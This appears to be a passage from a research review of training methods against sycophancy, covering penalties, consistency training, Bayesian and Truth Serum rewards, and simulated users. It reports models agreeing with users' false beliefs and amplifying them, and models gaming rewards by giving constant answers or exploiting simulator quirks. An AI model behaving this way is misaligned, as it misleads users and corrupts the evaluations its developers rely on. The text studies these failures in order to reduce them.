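To damp the loop, training has to weaken at least one of the influences in it. In the linear model's example of a growing belief, cutting the user's influence on the language model from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the loop gain to 1, and any larger cut makes the belief fade. Cutting the language model's influence on the user from 0.3 to 0.24, or its self-influence from 0.4 to 0.25, has the same effect. Most researchers have worked on the user's influence on the language model, which they can measure without recruiting users. Their methods change the model through training, unlike putting a DelusionScore in the prompt.

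### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues start from the model that ordinary RLHF would produce and look for the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The solution is to train as usual with a corrected reward:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is again scored 1 or 0, and there is no penalty when the user's belief is true. For a single prompt, the right size of penalty is

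λ = τ × ln [ mean of e^(reward/τ) for agreeing replies / mean of e^(reward/τ) for correcting replies ]

or zero if this comes out negative. As before, τ is the regularisation strength, and the means are over replies the starting model would write.

In the earlier example where every agreeing reply scored 0.4 more than every correcting one, λ is 0.4. The penalty cancels the gap, and agreement stays at 50% instead of rising to 88%. In the example where only one agreeing reply in ten scored highly, λ is 0 for gentle training and 0.35 for hard training. A developer who looked only at average scores would see that agreeing replies scored lower and apply no penalty, so hard training would still raise agreement to 85%.

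The penalty keeps training from making sycophancy worse, but a model that already agreed with a false belief half the time will keep doing so. Calculating λ separately for every prompt is also impractical. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a single penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement steady on average but lets it rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The hardest part is detecting agreement. A chatbot can support a belief by choosing which facts to mention, as the factual bot in Chandra and colleagues' model does, and a detector may classify this as neutral. Training against an imperfect detector then rewards the model for agreeing in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a program chose the best of several replies,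 and subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy.

### Giving the same answer with and without the user's opinion

A developer can avoid deciding which beliefs are false by training the model to reply as if the user had not stated an opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried two ways of doing this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the model answers a plain prompt, and the researchers then add a cue that should make no difference, such as a leading question. They train the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt:

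loss = −ln P(reply to the plain prompt | prompt with the cue added)

The second method trains the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to match across the two prompts. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well. Since the model supplies its own target replies, developers don't need a fixed set of training answers that may go out of date.

Consistency training preserves whatever the model would have said without the user's opinion in the prompt, including its mistakes. It also treats that opinion as irrelevant, which is reasonable for a leading question about chemistry but less so when a woman describes a partner she has lived with for years. In a long conversation, it is unclear what the prompt without her opinion would be. Removing only her latest statement of her belief leaves dozens of earlier ones in the context, along with the model's endorsements, but removing all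 of them may also remove the evidence she gave.

Atwell and colleagues try to train models to respond to an opinion only as far as it counts as evidence. The training target is the probability that Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own estimates. They tested two versions on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. BayesSFT fine-tunes the model on 600 of its own most coherent answers. The target is the same whether the prompt contains no opinion, a stranger's opinion or the user's. BayesDPO shows the model two candidate probabilities and trains it to prefer the one closer to the Bayesian answer. The table shows how far an opinion moved the model's log-odds after training.

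| Version | Total shift, asked once | Part specific to the user | Total shift, asked five times | Part specific to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| BayesSFT | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| BayesDPO | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Atwell and colleagues measure sycophancy as the part of the model's shift that is specific to the user, and both BayesSFT and BayesDPO reduced it. But BayesSFT did so partly by making the model follow strangers' opinions much more than before, and with five answers per question, the total shift grew from 0.51 to 0.77. The total matters more for a feedback loop, because a user who repeats an opinion adds no new evidence, so the model should not move at all the second time. BayesDPO reduced the total under both ways of asking, which makes it the more promising of the two. Neither method ensures that the model is right, since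 a model can update coherently from a bad starting estimate.

### Rewards that need no human raters

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys whose right answers nobody knows. The model reads a question together with the user's opinion and writes 64 replies. Each reply gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would say "true". Its reward is

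reward = ln(actual share of replies giving this answer / predicted share) + prediction score

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the 64 predictions. The prediction score reaches its maximum of zero when a reply's prediction matches the actual share. Suppose 70% of the replies say "false" and every reply's prediction was 60%. The first term is then ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.15, for "false" replies and ln(0.3/0.4), or −0.29, for "true" replies.

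An answer therefore earns more if it is more common than predicted. Copying the user is easy to predict, because the user's opinion is in the prompt. Once the predictions account for it, copying earns no bonus. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, a reply that copies the user earns less on average than an honest one, but they don't prove that training will reduce copying.

The main test compared the answers of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. Adding the opinion changed 23% of its answers before training and 4% afterwards, and its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. However, SmolLM3-3B was only one of five models. For the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the share of answers that changed rose by 1 to 3 percentage points after training, which could easily be chance.

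The researchers also trained the models on conversations in which a user pushes back for five turns and the model must pick one of two answers each turn. All five models held out longer after training, by 0.2 to 1.0 turns, and three of the increases were statistically significant. The user's messages did not depend on the model's replies, so this was a replay test.

Some of the improvement may come from models always giving the same answer, which would earn a perfect score on two of the three sets of conversations and an average of about 2.5 turns on the third. Phi-3, which improved the most, reached the maximum on those two sets during training but averaged only 2.96 turns on the third.

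The single-turn tests also produced models that rarely changed their answers. When the researchers dropped the prediction score from the reward, SmolLM3 ended up giving the same answer to nearly every question. Such a model doesn't change its answer to suit the user, but it is right only about half the time. Phi-3 did the same with the full reward, so the researchers chose an earlier version by hand, using the correct answers, which the method is not supposed to need.

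Fine-tuning on labelled examples worked slightly better than the Truth Serum and used about an eightieth of the compute. The Truth Serum is therefore most useful where nobody has labels, as with questions about a partner's feelings. But Mytsyk and colleagues tested only closed questions, most of which had known answers. They also point out that the reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

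### Rewarding the reasoning behind an answer

A model may give in to a user because it accepts her claim without thinking it through. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, try to fix this with a method called SMART. A search program first explores many lines of reasoning for each question, trying more branches where the model is unsure how to continue. Each step earns

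progress reward = uncertainty about the answer before the step − uncertainty after it

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is highest when the model gives all answers equal probability. A correct final answer earns a further reward of 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that earned high rewards.

Beigi and colleagues tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. When a user challenged a correct answer, the models' accuracy rose from 12–18% before training to 50–60% afterwards, close to their accuracy without a challenge. When the user's question contained a false claim, accuracy rose from 7–12% to 43–50%.

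The training carried over only partly to new wording. LLaMA2 was 52% accurate when the user challenged it in the words used in training, but 39% accurate when the wording changed slightly. Mytsyk and colleagues reconstructed SMART with several differences from the original, and their version reduced the share of changed answers only from 23% to 17%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The progress reward can also reward amplification, because a step that takes the model from 50% to 90% confidence in a wrong answer reduces its uncertainty just as much as if the answer were right. Only the reward for the final answer counts against such a step, and that reward requires someone to know the correct answer.

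### Knowing when to hold firm

With an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, a model could resist a user when it is probably right and give way when it is probably wrong. Zhang and colleagues built a system that relies on such an estimate and resists persuasion by giving weight to the model's first-turn answer. To check the estimate, they group the replies at each turn by confidence and measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Llama 3.1 on trivia questions, the gap was 6 percentage points on the first turn and 26 after one persuasive message.

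Their remedy is a small network that reads the model's internal state and estimates its confidence. They leave the language model unchanged and train only this network, with

loss = average of (accuracy of similar replies at the same turn − confidence)²

Replies count as similar if the model's own word probabilities gave them about the same confidence. After training, the gap following a persuasive message was 2 points. When the researchers trained the network on all turns pooled, the gap was still 21 points, because good estimates on the first turn hid overconfidence on the second.

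A well-calibrated estimate is not necessarily useful. If a model is right 60% of the time, a network that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers the model should defend. The researchers also ended each conversation once the model changed its answer, so they didn't test whether the estimate stays reliable after that. A developer could also show users the estimate so they know how much to trust a reply, which might weaken the model's influence on them.

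### Objectives aimed at the user's beliefs

An objective that limits the model's influence on the user has to define how much influence is too much, and this requires a baseline. In 2022 Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed one for recommender systems, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They use records of past behaviour to train a model of how users' preferences change, and then predict how a new recommender would change them. The recommender's training objective is, in outline,

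engagement − weight × distance of users' predicted preferences from a baseline trajectory

One possible baseline is how users' preferences would have developed without interference from the system. In simulations, recommenders trained to keep preferences near this baseline avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged.

A chatbot developer could apply the same penalty to beliefs, but the choice of baseline would matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a user starts at 60%, would have reached 70% without the loop, and has evidence that warrants 80%. The table gives the penalty, in log-odds, if the chatbot brings her to 80% by teaching her well and if it amplifies her belief to 90%.

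| Baseline | Penalty if she ends at 80% | Penalty if she ends at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting belief | 0.98 | 1.79 |
| Her belief with the loop cut | 0.54 | 1.35 |
| What the evidence warrants | 0 | 0.81 |

Only the last baseline avoids penalising good teaching, and for most questions nobody knows what that baseline is. If a user is becoming delusional without any help from the chatbot, the middle baseline shifts towards the delusion, so the objective penalises a chatbot that talks her out of it.

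**Removing credit for influence.** In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose that the designer mark part of the world as "delicate", such as the user's beliefs, and train the system to maximise only the effects of its actions that don't pass through that part. One way to do this is to score every step as if the user's beliefs had stayed on a baseline path.

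In the earlier example, showing Bob three conspiracy theories in a row earns +100 in total, because the first one converts him. If training scores all three as the sceptical Bob would, at −100 each, they earn −300, and the system does better by showing him none. But if the designer scores them by Bob's beliefs after his conversion, the same three earn +300.

Scoring later replies as if the user's beliefs had stayed at a baseline removes the incentive to change those beliefs, but it doesn't penalise the change itself. A flattering reply that scores well immediately may still change the user's beliefs as a side effect. The method also removes some of the reward for good teaching. A tutor's later lessons go well because the student understood the earlier ones, but if training holds the student's knowledge at a baseline, the earlier lessons get no credit for that later success.

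**Rewarding later accuracy.** Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants gave better advice when training used ratings from after the purchase. Where the truth eventually comes out, a developer could go further and score the user's belief instead of her satisfaction:

reward = ln(final credence in what turned out true) − ln(initial credence in it)

Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be true and the user starts at 60%. The model's average reward is 0.09 for raising her credence to 80%, 0.05 for raising it to 90%, and -0.05 for raising it to 95%. The average reward is highest when her credence matches the evidence, so the model is encouraged to help her learn what the evidence supports and discouraged from amplifying her belief beyond that.

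The baseline is her initial credence, so the chatbot also gets credit for anything she learns elsewhere during the conversation. Comparing her with similar users who had no chatbot would remove this credit. Good teaching still loses 0.69 in the one case in five where the claim turns out false, so the developer needs to average over many cases. Averaging doesn't help when the advice changes the outcome. If a chatbot convinces someone that her kettle will start a fire, she may unplug it, and a good warning will look wrong because there was no fire.

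### Training against simulated users

Objectives that cover more than a single reply need someone for the model to talk to during training. Real people are slow and expensive, and the conversations might harm them. Simulated users avoid these problems, but the model can learn to exploit their quirks. For example, if a simulated user dropped her delusion whenever the chatbot mentioned a doctor, training would teach the chatbot to mention doctors, even though that might not help a real person.

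When leading models play users, they differ from real people enough to affect results. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had the same GPT-5.5 agent work on a set of practical tasks with real users and with users played by three leading models. The agent succeeded with 64% of the real users and 82% to 84% of the simulated ones. The researchers then trained their own simulator on human conversations, some of which included people's notes on why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained it to be difficult in 13 realistic ways, such as gradually changing its requirements or refusing to clarify them. Agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine other simulated users. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely adapted to one simulator, though it doesn't show how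 they would do with people.

Training with a more difficult user simulator does not always improve an agent. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers trained agents that saw only part of what the simulated user said. These agents served uncommunicative users no better than agents trained with users who said everything.

Training can also give the simulator new quirks. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator for fooling a classifier that tells real users' messages from simulated ones. Within 75 training steps, the simulator learned to do this by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations. The researchers then retrained the classifier every 25 steps to keep up. The final simulator stayed on task and passed as natural in 46% of conversations, compared with 14% for the best earlier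 simulator. This test was lenient, because the simulator counted as natural if it fooled any one of three classifiers.

Measurements of sycophancy may depend less on the choice of simulated user than measurements of task success do. *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn benchmark, tested three chatbots with three different simulated users. Each chatbot's sycophancy rate varied by at most 7 percentage points across the simulated users, which is within chance for 100 scenarios. On the benchmark's other type of scenario, failure rates rose steeply with stronger simulated users. A simulated user good enough for testing may still be unsafe for training, because thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning can expose weaknesses in it that an ordinary chatbot would never trigger.

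These studies trained agents to complete tasks or simulators to sound human. None trained a chatbot to keep a simulated user's beliefs in line with the evidence, as damping the loop would require.

### Models that disagree too much

If the user in a benchmark is always wrong, a model that always disagrees gets a perfect score. Beigi and colleagues checked for this by collecting 1,000 questions that each model had first answered wrongly and having the user tentatively suggest the right answer. The table shows LLaMA2's results on this test and the earlier one where the user's question contained a false claim.

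| Method | Accuracy when the user is wrong | Accepts the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step, no training | 4% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 20% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 28% | 48% |
| SMART | 48% | 72% |

Fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning both improve on prompting in the first column, but the second column shows that these models reject more than half of valid corrections. SMART did well on both tests, so a model can resist errors and still accept valid corrections. Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model accepts corrections when it isn't prompted to reason, so the table doesn't show how much of the tendency to reject them came from training.

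The fine-tuning method in the table also narrowly beat the Truth Serum in Mytsyk and colleagues' comparison. Their sycophancy score counts every change of answer as a failure, even a change from wrong to right, so a model that ignored its users completely would get a perfect score. They also report accuracy, which would reveal a model that gives the same answer to every question, but not one that answers most questions correctly and never changes its answer in response to users.

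Even a model that always disagreed would damp the loop. The more strongly a user believed something, the harder the model would argue against it. Because it would do this whether or not she was right, its objections would be as uninformative as a sycophant's praise. A low loop gain therefore does not by itself show that a model is good for its users' beliefs.

A fairer test would make the user right half the time. On yes-or-no questions, always agreeing and always disagreeing would then both score 50%, and a model that ignored the user would score no better than it would without the user. To do better, a model would have to distinguish good reasons from bad ones. The test should also include users who start out wrong and later present real evidence, since a model trained to hold its position for five turns may keep that position despite the evidence.

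### What each method targets

Most of these methods aim to weaken the user's influence on the model, and their tests rarely use more than a fixed script. None of the studies measured whether training a chatbot this way slows the growth of a person's unwarranted belief over a long conversation.

| Method | Influence it targets | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | User on model | No training test of the exact penalty |
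| Consistency training | User on model | Single turns only |
| BayesSFT and BayesDPO | User on model | Single turns only |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | User on model | Single turns, and a replay test of five turns |
| SMART | User on model | Single turns, and a replay test with one challenge |
| Multi-turn calibration | User on model | Replay test with randomly chosen persuasive messages |
| Penalty on induced shifts | Model on user | Closed-loop test with simulated recommender users, not in conversation |
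| Path-specific objectives | Model on user, by removing the incentive | No test in conversation |
| Ratings after the outcome | Model on user | Single consultations about a purchase |
| Training against simulated users | Depends on the reward | Closed-loop tests of task success, not of belief |
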